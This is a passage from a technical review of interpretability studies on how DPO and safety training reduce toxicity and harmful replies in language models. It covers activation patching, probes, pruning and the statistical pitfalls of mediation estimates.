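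Yang and colleagues tested the toxic-neuron account with activation patching, which replaces some activations in one run of a network with those from another. They applied DPO to Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and the GPT-2 that Lee and colleagues had studied. For each model, they trained a toxicity probe, which reached at least 91% accuracy, and picked the 256 neurons whose vectors $\mathbf{v}_i$ lay closest to the probe's direction. They then ran the *original* model with those neurons' activations set to match the detoxified model's, averaged over the 1,199 prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt.

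If quieter toxic neurons were the whole explanation, the patched original model should have been about as civil as the detoxified one. It was nearly as toxic as before. For Llama, toxicity was 0.496 originally, 0.241 after DPO and 0.488 with the patch, so the toxic neurons' share of the fall was

$$\frac{0.496-0.488}{0.496-0.241}=\frac{0.008}{0.255}\approx 3\%.$$

The share is the estimated pure indirect effect through the 256 neurons divided by the total effect. It ranged from 2.5% to 24% across the four models. The share was highest in GPT-2, the model Lee and colleagues studied, so of the four models, GPT-2 fits their account best.

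Yang and colleagues then looked at every MLP neuron. With primes for the detoxified model, they calculated how much less each neuron pushed along the probe's direction after training:

$$\Delta_i=(m_i\mathbf{v}_i-m_i'\mathbf{v}_i')\cdot\frac{\mathbf{w}}{\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert}.$$

Between 52% and 58% of neurons had a positive $\Delta_i$, meaning they pushed less towards toxicity than before, while the rest pushed slightly more. The sums of these two effects are both large but mostly cancel, and the net change is the difference between them.

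The researchers divided the neurons with positive $\Delta_i$ into four groups by whether $\mathbf{v}_i$ points towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before training. Activations fell in neurons that point towards toxicity and rose in those that point away from it.

Negative activations make some of these neurons easy to overlook. For example, a neuron that points away from toxicity might have $\mathbf{v}_i\cdot\mathbf{w}=-0.5$, where $\mathbf{w}$ has length 1, and an activation of −0.10. The product is +0.05, so the neuron pushes towards toxicity. If training raises its activation to −0.06, the push falls to 0.03. In the three larger models, about half of all MLP neurons had negative activations before training.

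Patching all four groups together reproduced most or all of the fall:

| Model | Original | After DPO | Original with 256 toxic neurons patched (share of fall) | Original with four groups patched (share of fall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 (3.1%) | 0.278 (85.5%) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 (2.5%) | 0.260 (93.8%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 (16.5%) | 0.138 (116.8%) |
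| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 (23.9%) | 0.139 (121.2%) |

For Llama, the share is (0.496 − 0.278) / 0.255, or about 85%. For GPT-2 and Mistral, it exceeds 100%, which is possible because the patch leaves out the neurons that training shifted in the opposite direction.

The four groups together contain every neuron with a positive $\Delta_i$. In Llama that is 239,460 neurons, about half of all those in its MLPs. The result is strong evidence that the change is spread thinly across the network. It is weaker evidence that the four groups are meaningful units, because patching every neuron selected for pushing less towards toxicity would be expected to lower toxicity.

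We also cannot say how much each group contributes. In Llama, the four groups are nearly equal in size and account for similar amounts of the reduction along $\mathbf{w}$. But when Yang and colleagues patched them one after another, successive groups added about 3%, 9%, 29% and 44% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. A different order might well have produced different figures, because the effect of patching one group depends on which others have already been patched.

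In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues used no information from the detoxified model. They took the 55% of the original Llama's neurons most closely aligned with the probe, positively or negatively, and changed each one's activation by 1% in the direction that should reduce toxicity. The score fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO. Small changes across many neurons are therefore enough to reproduce DPO's effect on this test, although this result alone doesn't prove that DPO works the same way.

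The edit also did less damage to ordinary text prediction than DPO did. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. On Wikipedia text, DPO raised Llama's perplexity from about 7 to about 15, while the edit left it at about 7. However, Llama's continuations of Wikipedia sentences shared fewer words with the real text after the edit than after DPO.

#### What the patch contains

The patching results are less clear-cut than they appear because the activation averages come from tokens generated after each prompt. If each model generated its own tokens, as the description implies, the 85% includes the effect of differences in the generated text as well as changes in how the model processes text.

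It is also unclear exactly what the patch does. Yang and colleagues say they set activations to match the detoxified model's averages. Taken literally, this would hold half of Llama's neurons at constant values whatever the text, which should ruin its predictions. Yet the patched Llama had the same perplexity as the original, to the precision reported. Perhaps the patch instead added the average change to each activation. The patched neurons would then still respond to the text, and the experiment would test a constant offset much like the one Lee and colleagues described.

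### What a probe can still read

Waldis and colleagues measured how much information about toxicity a model's activations contain. For each layer, they averaged the activations over a prompt or a reply and trained a linear probe to predict a toxicity score from the average. They measured *encoding strength* as the correlation between the probe's predictions and the actual scores. In six pre-trained models, the probes predicted the prompt's toxicity best in the first third of the layers, where the correlation reached 0.83.

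Instruction-tuned versions of those models encoded the prompt's toxicity more strongly and the reply's toxicity less strongly, especially in the upper layers. They were also much less toxic, and their frequent use of stock assistant phrases explains only a little of that difference.

Across the twelve models, those whose reply activations encoded the *prompt's* toxicity more strongly wrote less toxic replies to toxic prompts, with a correlation of up to −0.89. Waldis and colleagues conclude that information about the prompt's toxicity helps a model write less toxic text. The correlation only weakly supports this. On toxic prompts, the six pre-trained models had an expected maximum toxicity between 0.58 and 0.63, and the six instruction-tuned models between 0.21 and 0.42, so anything that instruction tuning consistently changes would correlate strongly with toxicity.

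A comparison between kinds of toxicity even suggests the opposite relationship. Models produced more of the kinds they encoded more strongly, such as profanity and sexually explicit language, which depend more on single words than threats do.

To test for causation, Waldis and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in the pre-trained OLMo, choosing layers 2 to 10 because they encode toxicity strongly. Expected maximum toxicity, which is scored from 0 to 1, rose by 0.020 on average and by 0.062 when they skipped layer 7. For profanity, the rise reached 0.160.

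This shows that those layers help keep toxicity down, but not that they do so by encoding it. Skipping a layer removes everything it computes, including grammar and topic, and a damaged model may produce cruder text. A more specific test would remove only the direction the probe uses. The experiment also used a single model that had received no safety training, so it can't show what such training changes.

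The results for DPO were quite different. Waldis and colleagues probed versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 and the multilingual model Aya-23 that other researchers had detoxified with DPO. Toxicity fell, as expected, but probes could also recover less information at every layer, especially the upper ones. Probes even became worse at predicting how many words the prompt contained, so the loss was not specific to toxicity.

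The names of these detoxified models indicate that their makers used QLoRA, which trains small additional matrices on top of a compressed copy of the model. Compression alone probably doesn't explain the loss, because Waldis and colleagues found almost no difference when they compressed OLMo.

### Do the two findings conflict?

Instruction tuning and DPO both lowered toxicity, but the models encoded more information about the prompt's toxicity after instruction tuning and less after DPO. These findings are compatible, but the DPO models are counterexamples to the general claim that less toxic models are less toxic *because* they encode more about the prompt's toxicity. Stronger encoding therefore cannot mediate every fall in toxicity.

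The training tasks may explain the difference. An instruction-tuned model has to respond to what the user said, and recognising an insult helps it do that. In the DPO data that Lee and colleagues built, and that Yang and colleagues also used, every prompt came from Wikipedia and the preferred reply was always the non-toxic one. A model could therefore lower the loss without distinguishing abusive prompts from polite ones. If the detoxified models that Waldis and colleagues probed learned from similar data, their training did little to reward preserving that distinction.

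The loss of information is also consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO bypasses toxic neurons without removing them, because their claim concerns weights and the probes read activations. A neuron can keep its vector $\mathbf{v}_i$ unchanged while the activations that reach it carry less information about the text.

The two measures also respond to different kinds of change. Suppose DPO added exactly the same offset $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to the activations $\mathbf{h}$ of every text. For any probe direction $\mathbf{w}$ and toxicity score $t$,

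$$\operatorname{corr}\big(\mathbf{w}\cdot(\mathbf{h}+\boldsymbol{\delta}),\,t\big)=\operatorname{corr}\big(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h},\,t\big),$$

because adding the constant $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to every prediction does not affect a correlation. A pure offset could lower toxicity a great deal without removing any information that a probe could read. The losses that Waldis and colleagues found must therefore come from some other change, at least in their three models.

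That other change may have little to do with toxicity. A probe had difficulty predicting prompt length from the model's representations, and Llama's perplexity doubled in the study by Yang and colleagues. Both results suggest general damage to the representations. Yang and colleagues' patch lowered toxicity without raising perplexity, which suggests that DPO's effect on toxicity can be at least partly separated from this damage. The same may not hold for the models that Waldis and colleagues studied, since different researchers trained them.

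### Is the change confined to a few layers?

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite of the one Yang and colleagues drew. The study took Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with 16 layers, and its tuned version. (A figure labels the tuned model "DPO", but the text describes it as Meta's instruction-tuned model, made by supervised fine-tuning.) The outcome was preference, not toxicity. For 80 prompts, each with a reply $y_w$ that people had preferred and a reply $y_l$ that they had rejected, Chaudhury measured the margin

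$$\log p(y_w\mid x)-\log p(y_l\mid x).$$

Copying the tuned model's activations into the original model, one layer at a time, increased this margin, with the largest effect in the middle layers. Chaudhury then used a regression to test which layers' differences between the two models predicted the increase, and the regression selected only layer 8. Chaudhury concludes from this that alignment is localised in the middle of the network.

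The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It comes from one pair of models, as the paper acknowledges. The coefficient for layer 8 was also negative (−0.18), meaning patching helped less on prompts where the two models differed more at that layer, which is odd if that layer carries the improvement.

The weak effect of patching the late layers is also puzzling. If the patch replaced the whole residual stream at every position, patching the last layer should have transferred nearly everything, because only the output vectors come after it. Either the patch was narrower, or much of the difference between the models lies in their output vectors.

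Chaudhury also copied activations in the other direction, from the original model into the tuned one, and the margin hardly changed. Chaudhury takes this as a sign that alignment information flows one way, but redundancy could also explain it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the margin is 0 in the original model, 10 in the tuned one, and 9 in each of the two mixed versions. The tuned activations are then almost enough by themselves, and so are the tuned model's later weights. The two pure effects are 9 each and the total effect is 10, so the interaction is −8. If redundancy is the explanation, the middle layers can produce the change but aren't necessary for it, so calling them *the* location of alignment would be misleading.

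### A few weights that harmful replies depend on

A study from April 2026 looked for individual weights instead of layers. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, searched for weights that a model needs in order to comply with harmful requests but can do without elsewhere. For each weight $W_{ij}$, they computed

$$I(W_{ij})=W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}},\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log p(\text{harmful reply}\mid\text{request}).$$

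To a first approximation, setting the weight to zero changes the loss $\mathcal{L}$ by $-I(W_{ij})$, so removing a weight with a strongly negative score would make the harmful reply less likely. Orgad and colleagues *pruned* (set to zero) the weights with the most negative scores, but kept those that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

Pruning between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, was enough to reduce harmful replies. When Llama's reply was made to begin with the first words of a compliant answer, pruning lowered its harmfulness from 0.55 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pruning the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Weights found using requests for malware also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harmful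 reply seem to depend on some of the same weights.

The pruned models could still recognise and explain harm, though not perfectly. The pruned Llama labelled 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%, and refused 70.1% of ordinary questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. When the researchers also disabled refusal, pruned models often answered harmful requests with gibberish. The weights for harmful replies are therefore "distinct" in that they overlap little with those for trivia or mathematics, but they are not cleanly separate from those involved in caution.

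#### Does safety training create the separation?

Orgad and colleagues compared models before and after safety training by measuring how much pruning could reduce harmfulness without much loss of general knowledge. When they allowed accuracy on trivia questions to fall by no more than 0.05, pruning removed 92.2% of harmfulness in the instruction-tuned Llama but only 47.5% in the pre-trained one.

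OLMo-3-7B allows a closer look, because its developers released versions from successive stages of training. The table shows the largest reduction for a loss of up to 0.10 in accuracy, always with a compliant opening supplied. Orgad and colleagues tested only the last three versions with refusal disabled:

| OLMo-3-7B after | Reduction in harmfulness | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
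| Pre-training | 47.1% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| DPO | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mostly by making the model refuse, so much of the benefit disappeared when the model could not refuse, whereas pruning after DPO impaired the harmful reply itself. This is some of the best evidence that preference training reorganises a network as well as adding a refusal.

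Orgad and colleagues say this evidence falls short of proof because they ran no controlled experiment. DPO always came after supervised fine-tuning, so more training of another kind might have had the same effect. The pre-trained Qwen2.5-14B was already nearly as separable as its instruction-tuned version (93.5% against 96.3%, for a loss of up to 0.05). Orgad and colleagues suspect its pretraining data included examples of refusal.

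The finding about these few weights is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding about hundreds of thousands of neurons, because the two groups asked different questions. Orgad and colleagues asked which weights a given model needs to produce a harmful reply, while Yang and colleagues asked which activations carry the difference that DPO made. Removing the weights needed for harmful replies can stop those replies, but it doesn't show where in the network DPO had earlier reduced toxicity.

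Similar caution applies to other pruning results. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reviews work that found sparse sets of weights whose removal weakens the effect of safety training. Freezing those weights during later fine-tuning did not keep the models safe. A behaviour can depend on certain weights and still be undone by changes to others.

### Changed representation or changed use?

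Most of these studies do not separate changed representations from changed use of them by later layers. Yang and colleagues come close, since they patched activations into the original model and recovered most of the fall. But they patched every layer at once, and a neuron's activation can change for either reason. With primes for the detoxified model,

$$m_i'-m_i=\big[\phi(\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}')-\phi(\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{x})\big]+\big[\phi(\mathbf{k}_i'\cdot\mathbf{x}')-\phi(\mathbf{k}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}')\big].$$

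The first bracket is the effect of a changed representation $\mathbf{x}$ arriving at the neuron, and the second is the effect of applying changed weights $\mathbf{k}_i$ to that representation. The patch copies the sum of the two. It does make it unlikely that DPO works in these models mainly by altering the output vectors, a change Han and colleagues made deliberately.

| Result | What changed | Reason |
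|---|---|---|
| Toxic neurons in GPT-2 (Lee and colleagues) | Representation | The residual stream shifted before it reached neurons whose own weights barely moved |
| Information lost after DPO (Waldis and colleagues) | Representation | Probes read less from the activations, but nobody measured how much this lowers toxicity |
| Prompt toxicity in instruction-tuned models (Waldis and colleagues) | Representation | Probes read more from the activations, but the link to lower toxicity is a correlation |
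| Unsafe inputs and the null space (Jain and colleagues) | Use, then representation | An altered MLP treats the same input differently, which changes what all later layers receive |
| Four groups of neurons (Yang and colleagues) | Undetermined | The patch covers all layers and combines both causes |
| Middle layers (Chaudhury) | Undetermined | Tuned activations and tuned later layers each seem to be nearly enough alone |
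| Sparse weights for harmful replies (Orgad and colleagues) | Undetermined | Pruning shows which weights a model needs, not how its activations differ from the original's |

None of these studies shows DPO lowering toxicity only by changing how the model uses a representation that itself stays the same. Such a case may not exist, because DPO makes many small changes spread across the network. Where a representation did change, as in GPT-2, it may not have been the model's representation of the *prompt*. Finding out would require swapping activations at the prompt's positions and at the reply's positions separately.

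## When do mediation estimates inside a network mislead?

Activation patching can give two very different estimates of the same component's effect, depending on which run receives the patch. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed in 2026 that this happens because a component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Their experiments compare two prompts in one model, but much of the argument also applies to comparing an original model with a detoxified one. The topic of conversation, unnatural activations, probes or the toxicity classifier can also make estimates wrong.

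### Every component has a bypass

When researchers patch one attention head, its output $h$ is added to $r$, the sum of everything the earlier layers wrote to the residual stream and the output of the other heads in the same layer. Later layers receive only the sum $r+h$, so the outcome is $Y=\Psi(r+h)$, where $\Psi$ is all the computation that follows.

We call $r$ the head's *bypass* because it carries information about the prompt to later layers without passing through the head. For an MLP, the bypass is the stream that enters it. Every component has a bypass because layers only add to the stream.

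Changing the prompt changes both terms. With subscript 0 for the baseline prompt and 1 for the treated one, the four possible runs are

$$\begin{aligned}Y(0,M(0))&=\Psi(r_0+h_0), & Y(0,M(1))&=\Psi(r_0+h_1),\\ Y(1,M(0))&=\Psi(r_1+h_0), & Y(1,M(1))&=\Psi(r_1+h_1).\end{aligned}$$

### Why the direction of the patch matters

Putting the treated activation $h_1$ into the baseline run leaves the bypass at $r_0$ and changes the outcome by $\Psi(r_0+h_1)-\Psi(r_0+h_0)$, the pure indirect effect. The reverse patch puts $h_0$ into the treated run, and the outcome drops by $\Psi(r_1+h_1)-\Psi(r_1+h_0)$. This drop equals the pure indirect effect plus the interaction, the part of the total effect that arises only when treatment and mediator change together. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the reverse patch is now the default way to measure a component's importance, so many published scores include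 an unmeasured interaction.

Suppose the head and its bypass each contribute 0 at baseline and 1 under treatment, and let $z$ be their sum. If the later layers compute $\max(0,z-1)$, the outcome is 1 only when both contributions are present, so the total effect is 1. Adding the head's contribution to the baseline run then changes nothing, while removing it from the treated run lowers the outcome by 1. If the later layers compute $\min(1,z)$, the total effect is also 1, but either contribution is enough, so adding the head's contribution to the baseline run raises the outcome by 1 and removing it from the treated run changes nothing.

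The interaction is zero if the later layers respond linearly to the stream. Otherwise, let $\delta_M=h_1-h_0$ be the change in the component and $\delta_B=r_1-r_0$ the change in its bypass. If $\Psi$ is smooth, then

$$\text{INT}=\delta_M^{\top}\bar{H}\,\delta_B,\qquad |\text{INT}|\le\lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max_{z}\lVert\nabla^2\Psi(z)\rVert.$$

Here $\nabla^2\Psi$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply the later layers' response curves. $\bar{H}$ is its average over the parallelogram whose corners are the four sums above, and the maximum is over the same region. The interaction is therefore at most the product of the distance the component moves, the distance its bypass moves, and the greatest curvature in that region. If the stream were a single number and $\Psi(z)=z^2$, the interaction would be $2\delta_M\delta_B$, and halving both changes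 would cut it to a quarter.

To see how much this matters, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in a model by each effect and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task whose two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural.

Estimates from the two patching directions agreed less when the prompts differed more. In one task, a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The correlation was 0.919 when the altered prompt only swapped the names, but 0.509 when it replaced them all with new ones. It fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium with the new names, and to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL on a task about the year in which an event ended. Two studies of the same behaviour could therefore pick out different heads just because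 they patched in different directions.

Standard benchmarks may not reveal the problem. Researchers often check their methods on small transformers compiled from known programs, but 99 of the 129 such transformers that Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined had practically no interaction anywhere.

### Important heads that look unimportant

The name task is a good test case because earlier researchers had identified the 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads that perform it, partly by disabling heads in groups. They found "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output, and backup heads, some of which take over when the name movers are disabled.

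The most important name mover looks fairly unimportant in the usual test, which removes a head from the ordinary run. Putting its activation into the run with the altered prompt raised the right name's logit relative to the wrong one's by 2.575, more than any other head did. Removing it lowered that difference by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth. Another name mover ranked second in the insertion test but 142nd in the removal test, because removing it slightly improved the answer. Four of the backup heads fell from ranks between 4 and 12 for insertion to ranks between 15 and 128 for removal.

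The usual explanation is that other heads compensate. One backup head fits this explanation, since the damage from removing it rose from 0.05 in the intact network to 0.31 once the name movers were disabled. But three of the four backup heads that fell in the ranking were no more important than before once the name movers were disabled. A negative interaction therefore suggests that something else can compensate for a head, but doesn't identify what.

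Patching into the baseline run can also miss important heads. A head that helps to detect repeated names had an effect of only 0.020 when patched into that run, whose altered prompt contains no repeated name. Removing the same head from the ordinary run caused a loss of 1.082, the second largest of any head.

Testing every combination of components would reveal such cases, but it is impractical in a large model. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, instead repeats its search for safety neurons in several rounds to find the ones that act as backups.

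### Patching between an original and a detoxified model

Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not patch between models, so applying their result to detoxification is an inference. One difference is that two prompts pass through the same later layers, whereas training can change those layers too. Let $\Psi_0$ and $\Psi_1$ be the later layers of the original and the detoxified model, and let $D=\Psi_1-\Psi_0$. The interaction then has an extra term:

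$$\text{INT}=\delta_M^{\top}\bar{H}_0\,\delta_B+\big[D(r_1+h_1)-D(r_1+h_0)\big].$$

The extra term can be large even if the later layers are linear in both models and the bypass has not changed. For example, suppose training lowers a component's contribution from 1 to 0 and also halves the later layers' response to the stream. Patching the component then lowers the outcome by 1 in the original model but changes it by only 0.5 in the detoxified one.

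DPO changes the weights very little, which is a reason to expect a small interaction. If the component, its bypass and the later layers all change slightly, each term in the interaction formula is a product of two small quantities, while the pure indirect effect depends on only one. The interaction should then shrink faster than the pure indirect effect as the changes get smaller.

This may not hold for toxicity, though. Small changes in weights can add up to larger changes in activations. Yang and colleagues report that the typical neuron's activation shifted by 0.66% in Llama but by 16.71% in Mistral, and some neurons shifted much more. Patching half of a model's neurons is also a large change, even if the change to each neuron is small. Finally, the bound applies to smooth outcomes such as logits, while the toxicity of a reply can jump when an insult replaces a harmless word as the most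 probable token.

Evidence from pairs of models is limited and mixed. In Zhou's stitching experiments, the interaction was 1.68 logits, more than two-thirds of the effect of the tuned later layers when they received tuned representations.

In contrast, Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found almost no interaction between two stages in the training of Olmo-3-7B. The model was solving addition problems, and the patches came from problems with a different digit carried from the previous column. The effect of a patch barely depended on which version produced the activations and which received them. The interaction was −0.025 nats (a logarithmic unit of probability), with a 95% interval from −0.084 to 0.030. But the result comes from only 15 pairs of problems, and Dalton calls it exploratory because the patches had failed an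 earlier, better controlled test. Anyone who patches between an original and a detoxified model should therefore measure the interaction rather than assume it is small.

#### Why a share can exceed 100%

Since the total effect is the sum of the pure indirect effect, the pure direct effect and the interaction,

$$\frac{\text{PIE}}{\text{TE}}=1-\frac{\text{PDE}+\text{INT}}{\text{TE}}.$$

The share exceeds 100% whenever the direct effect and the interaction combined have the opposite sign to the total effect. Similarly, in the name task, disabling the 26 heads that perform it lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but disabling all 144 lowers it by only 3.68, so the 26 heads account for 129% of the loss. Without them, the remaining heads push the model towards the wrong name.

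The shares above 100% that Yang and colleagues found for Mistral and GPT-2 could have more than one cause. In GPT-2, patching the four groups of neurons lowered toxicity by 0.406, compared with 0.335 for DPO, which leaves +0.071 for the direct effect and the interaction combined. This remainder could come from a positive direct effect through the neurons left out of the patch, or from a positive interaction.

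Running the detoxified model with the original model's activations in those four groups would separate the direct effect from the interaction. A score of 0.616 would mean a direct effect of +0.071 and no interaction, while a score of 0.445 would mean a direct effect of −0.100 and an interaction of +0.171. Yang and colleagues only patched the detoxified model's activations into the original model.

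A share can also exceed 100% on one set of prompts and not on another. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) copied the activations of about 20,000 neurons from a DPO-trained Llama-2 into the pre-DPO version. On one set of harmful prompts, this lowered the safety score (lower is safer) from −2.4 to −12.0, while full DPO lowered it to −11.8, giving a share of 102%. On another set, copying the activations lowered the score from 5.0 to −8.0, while full DPO lowered it to −11.0, giving a share of 81%.

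#### What the missing direction could change

The missing patch also matters for the dispute over toxic neurons. The small share that Yang and colleagues attribute to those neurons is a pure indirect effect, measured in a model that DPO has not otherwise changed. If quieting the neurons lowered toxicity only in combination with DPO's other changes, this estimate would be small even if the reduction were large. Yang and colleagues write that their patching captures interactions between toxic neurons and the rest. The other neurons can respond to the patch, but they keep their original weights, so the patching misses any interaction with the changes DPO made to them.

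Restoring the toxic neurons' original activations in the detoxified model would show whether DPO's effect depends on lowering them. If much of the toxicity came back, lowering those activations would be necessary for much of the effect, though far from sufficient. If little came back, the case against the toxic-neuron account would be stronger.

For this reason, researchers should report both patches along with the scores of the two unpatched models. The sizes of the two effects then suggest how the component works:

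| Detoxified activations in the original model | Original activations in the detoxified model | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect | Small effect | Other changes can do the same work |
| Small effect | Large effect | The component works only together with other changes |
| About the same effect | About the same effect | Little interaction |

Chaudhury did patch in both directions, and those results fit the first row.

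### Adjusting for the topic of conversation

Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) had already warned of a different problem in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*. Some topics, such as politics, attract more toxic language than others, so a component that only responds to politics may look responsible for toxicity.

One study gave prompts from RealToxicityPrompts to two small instruction-tuned models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, and used GPT-4 to label the replies as toxic or not. It sorted the prompts into three clusters by topic and estimated how much of the prompt's effect on toxicity passed through each MLP, with and without adjusting for topic. After the adjustment, the effect was spread more evenly across the MLPs, especially in Bloomz, so toxicity looked less localised.

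The evidence is preliminary. Only 7.5% of Bloomz's replies and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's were toxic, and toxicity differed little between the clusters (from 6.6% to 8.7% in Bloomz), so the adjustment had little to correct. Fotouhi and colleagues also reweighted ordinary runs rather than patching, and reweighting works only if similar activations can occur with different prompts. In a language model the prompt determines the activations, so they had to compress both prompts and activations heavily to get any overlap.

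Topic can mislead researchers when they choose which neurons to patch, even though it cannot confound a comparison between an original and a detoxified model that receive the same prompts. If the toxic comments used to train a probe are more often about politics than the non-toxic ones, the probe partly learns to detect politics, and the "toxic" neurons selected with it partly respond to politics too.

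In a later study, Ganguli and Moraffah kept the topic roughly constant by using closely matched requests. Late MLPs still stood out, but no small block of neurons had a statistically significant effect by itself. This result fits a mechanism spread across many neurons at least as well as it fits their interpretation, which is that very few neurons are responsible. Backup neurons could also have hidden an effect, because they patched only the runs with harmful requests.

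In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated shared influences such as topic and style from the activations themselves and adjusted for them when choosing attention heads. They then pushed the chosen heads' activations away from toxicity. On one set of prompts, this lowered Llama-3-8B's average toxicity from 0.250 to 0.183. Choosing heads by how well a probe could read toxicity from them lowered it to 0.208. The adjustment may have helped, but the two ways of choosing heads also differ in other respects. Neither study compared how localised toxicity looked with and without adjusting for topic, so nobody seems to have properly tested the 2024 finding.

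### Activations that neither model would produce

A patched run combines activations that may never occur together. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that for nearly all shapes, swapping coordinates between natural states will eventually produce an unnatural one. They also found unnatural states when they tested three popular methods.

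Such states can be harmless, for instance when the next layer ignores the unusual part, but they can also activate pathways that the network never normally uses. Grant and colleagues built a tiny network that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B input made the network label it A. For one of the two B inputs, this happened only because the patch activated a unit that stays silent for every natural input. No A input gets its label through that unit, so the experiment misleadingly suggests that the network uses the average difference. When they moved the patched state back into the range of natural A states, the network no longer labelled it A.

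The detoxification results show signs of a similar problem. When Yang and colleagues patched the four groups of neurons, all four models became worse at reproducing the words of real Wikipedia text. In GPT-2, the overlap score fell from 0.193 to 0.170, whereas DPO left it at 0.195. Patching therefore damages the model as well as partly detoxifying it, and some of the drop in toxicity may come from that damage.

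Patching activations between models can also mislead, because training may change what an activation represents. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the direction representing truthfulness was very similar before and after post-training and worked in both versions of a model. The direction for refusal changed, and the original one had only limited effect in the trained version. A cross-model patch may therefore have no effect because the receiving model cannot use the activations, even if they are important in the model they came from.

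Chen and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using a training method that only rescales each neuron's activation and leaves the neuron's weights unchanged. They also recomputed the donor model's activations after every new token, so both models were always processing the same text. As a control, they patched the same number of random neurons from the same layers and found no effect. This control shows that the choice of neurons mattered, but it doesn't show that the patched states were natural.

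Grant and colleagues recommend checking for unnatural states by reporting how far patched activations lie from natural ones and repeating the test in different contexts, since a patch that looks harmless in one context may change behaviour in another. Researchers can also move the patched activations back into the natural range, as in the tiny network, and see whether the effect remains. None of these checks rules out a hidden pathway.

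The outcome measure can also hide a broken run. Chaudhury replaced a layer's activations with random noise and found that the margin between the preferred and rejected replies hardly changed. Chaudhury treats this as a successful control, but the noise may have made both replies very improbable, leaving the difference between them near zero. Reporting the two probabilities separately would show whether the model was still working.

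### Probes can read information the model does not use

A probe can show that activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. Dalton trained probes to predict whether an addition problem involved a carry into a given column. Using activations at the end of the prompt, the probes were accurate about 71% of the time before the later stages of training and 74% after, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common answer. Dalton then moved the activations along the probe's direction, as if the carry had changed. This raised the model's preference for the answer with the changed carry no more than moving the activations equally far in random directions did. The average differences were 0.004 and −0.002 nats, and both intervals included zero.

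These patches altered one layer at one token, so the model may still use information about carries that is spread over several layers or tokens. But the result shows that an accurate probe can give a direction with no detectable effect on the answer.

Toxicity probes have passed a weak version of this test. When Yang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the probe's direction from Llama's last layer, average toxicity fell from 0.496 to 0.335. However, the output vectors closest to these probes' directions belong mostly to obscenities, so subtracting the direction just before the output reduces swearing almost directly. The drop in toxicity therefore doesn't show that earlier layers use the direction to determine what the model writes, or that DPO lowers toxicity through it.

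A stricter test would shift earlier activations along the probe's direction by an amount that occurs naturally, measure the toxicity of the reply, and compare it with the toxicity after equally large shifts in random directions. The same test would help show whether the model had been using the information that Waldis and colleagues found missing after DPO. If it hadn't, losing that information wouldn't affect toxicity.

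### Low toxicity scores from broken text

A classifier may score text as non-toxic because it is nonsense. *CausalDetox* shows how far this can go. Wang, Chen and colleagues varied how strongly they pushed the activations of the chosen heads and measured toxicity with Detoxify. They also measured perplexity, where higher is worse, and had GPT-4o-mini rate fluency on a three-point scale, where higher is better:

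| Model | Strength of push | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 72 heads | 5 | 0.323 | 14.0 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B, 72 heads | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B, 18 heads | 2 | 0.289 | 9.5 | 1.79 |
| Mistral-7B, 18 heads | 5 | 0.046 | 71.8 | 0.30 |

The strongest settings score by far the best on toxicity, but they also wreck the text. In a mediation analysis that measured only toxicity, a patch that did the same damage would appear to carry nearly all of the effect of training.

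It would be better to sort the replies in each of the four runs into three groups (toxic, coherent and civil, incoherent) and report each group's share than to discard the incoherent replies. The patch influences which replies are discarded. If it turns the replies to the most provocative prompts into nonsense, the remaining replies come from milder prompts and will look civil. Measuring perplexity on Wikipedia text can't replace counting incoherent replies, since a model can predict an encyclopaedia well and still produce nonsense after an insult.

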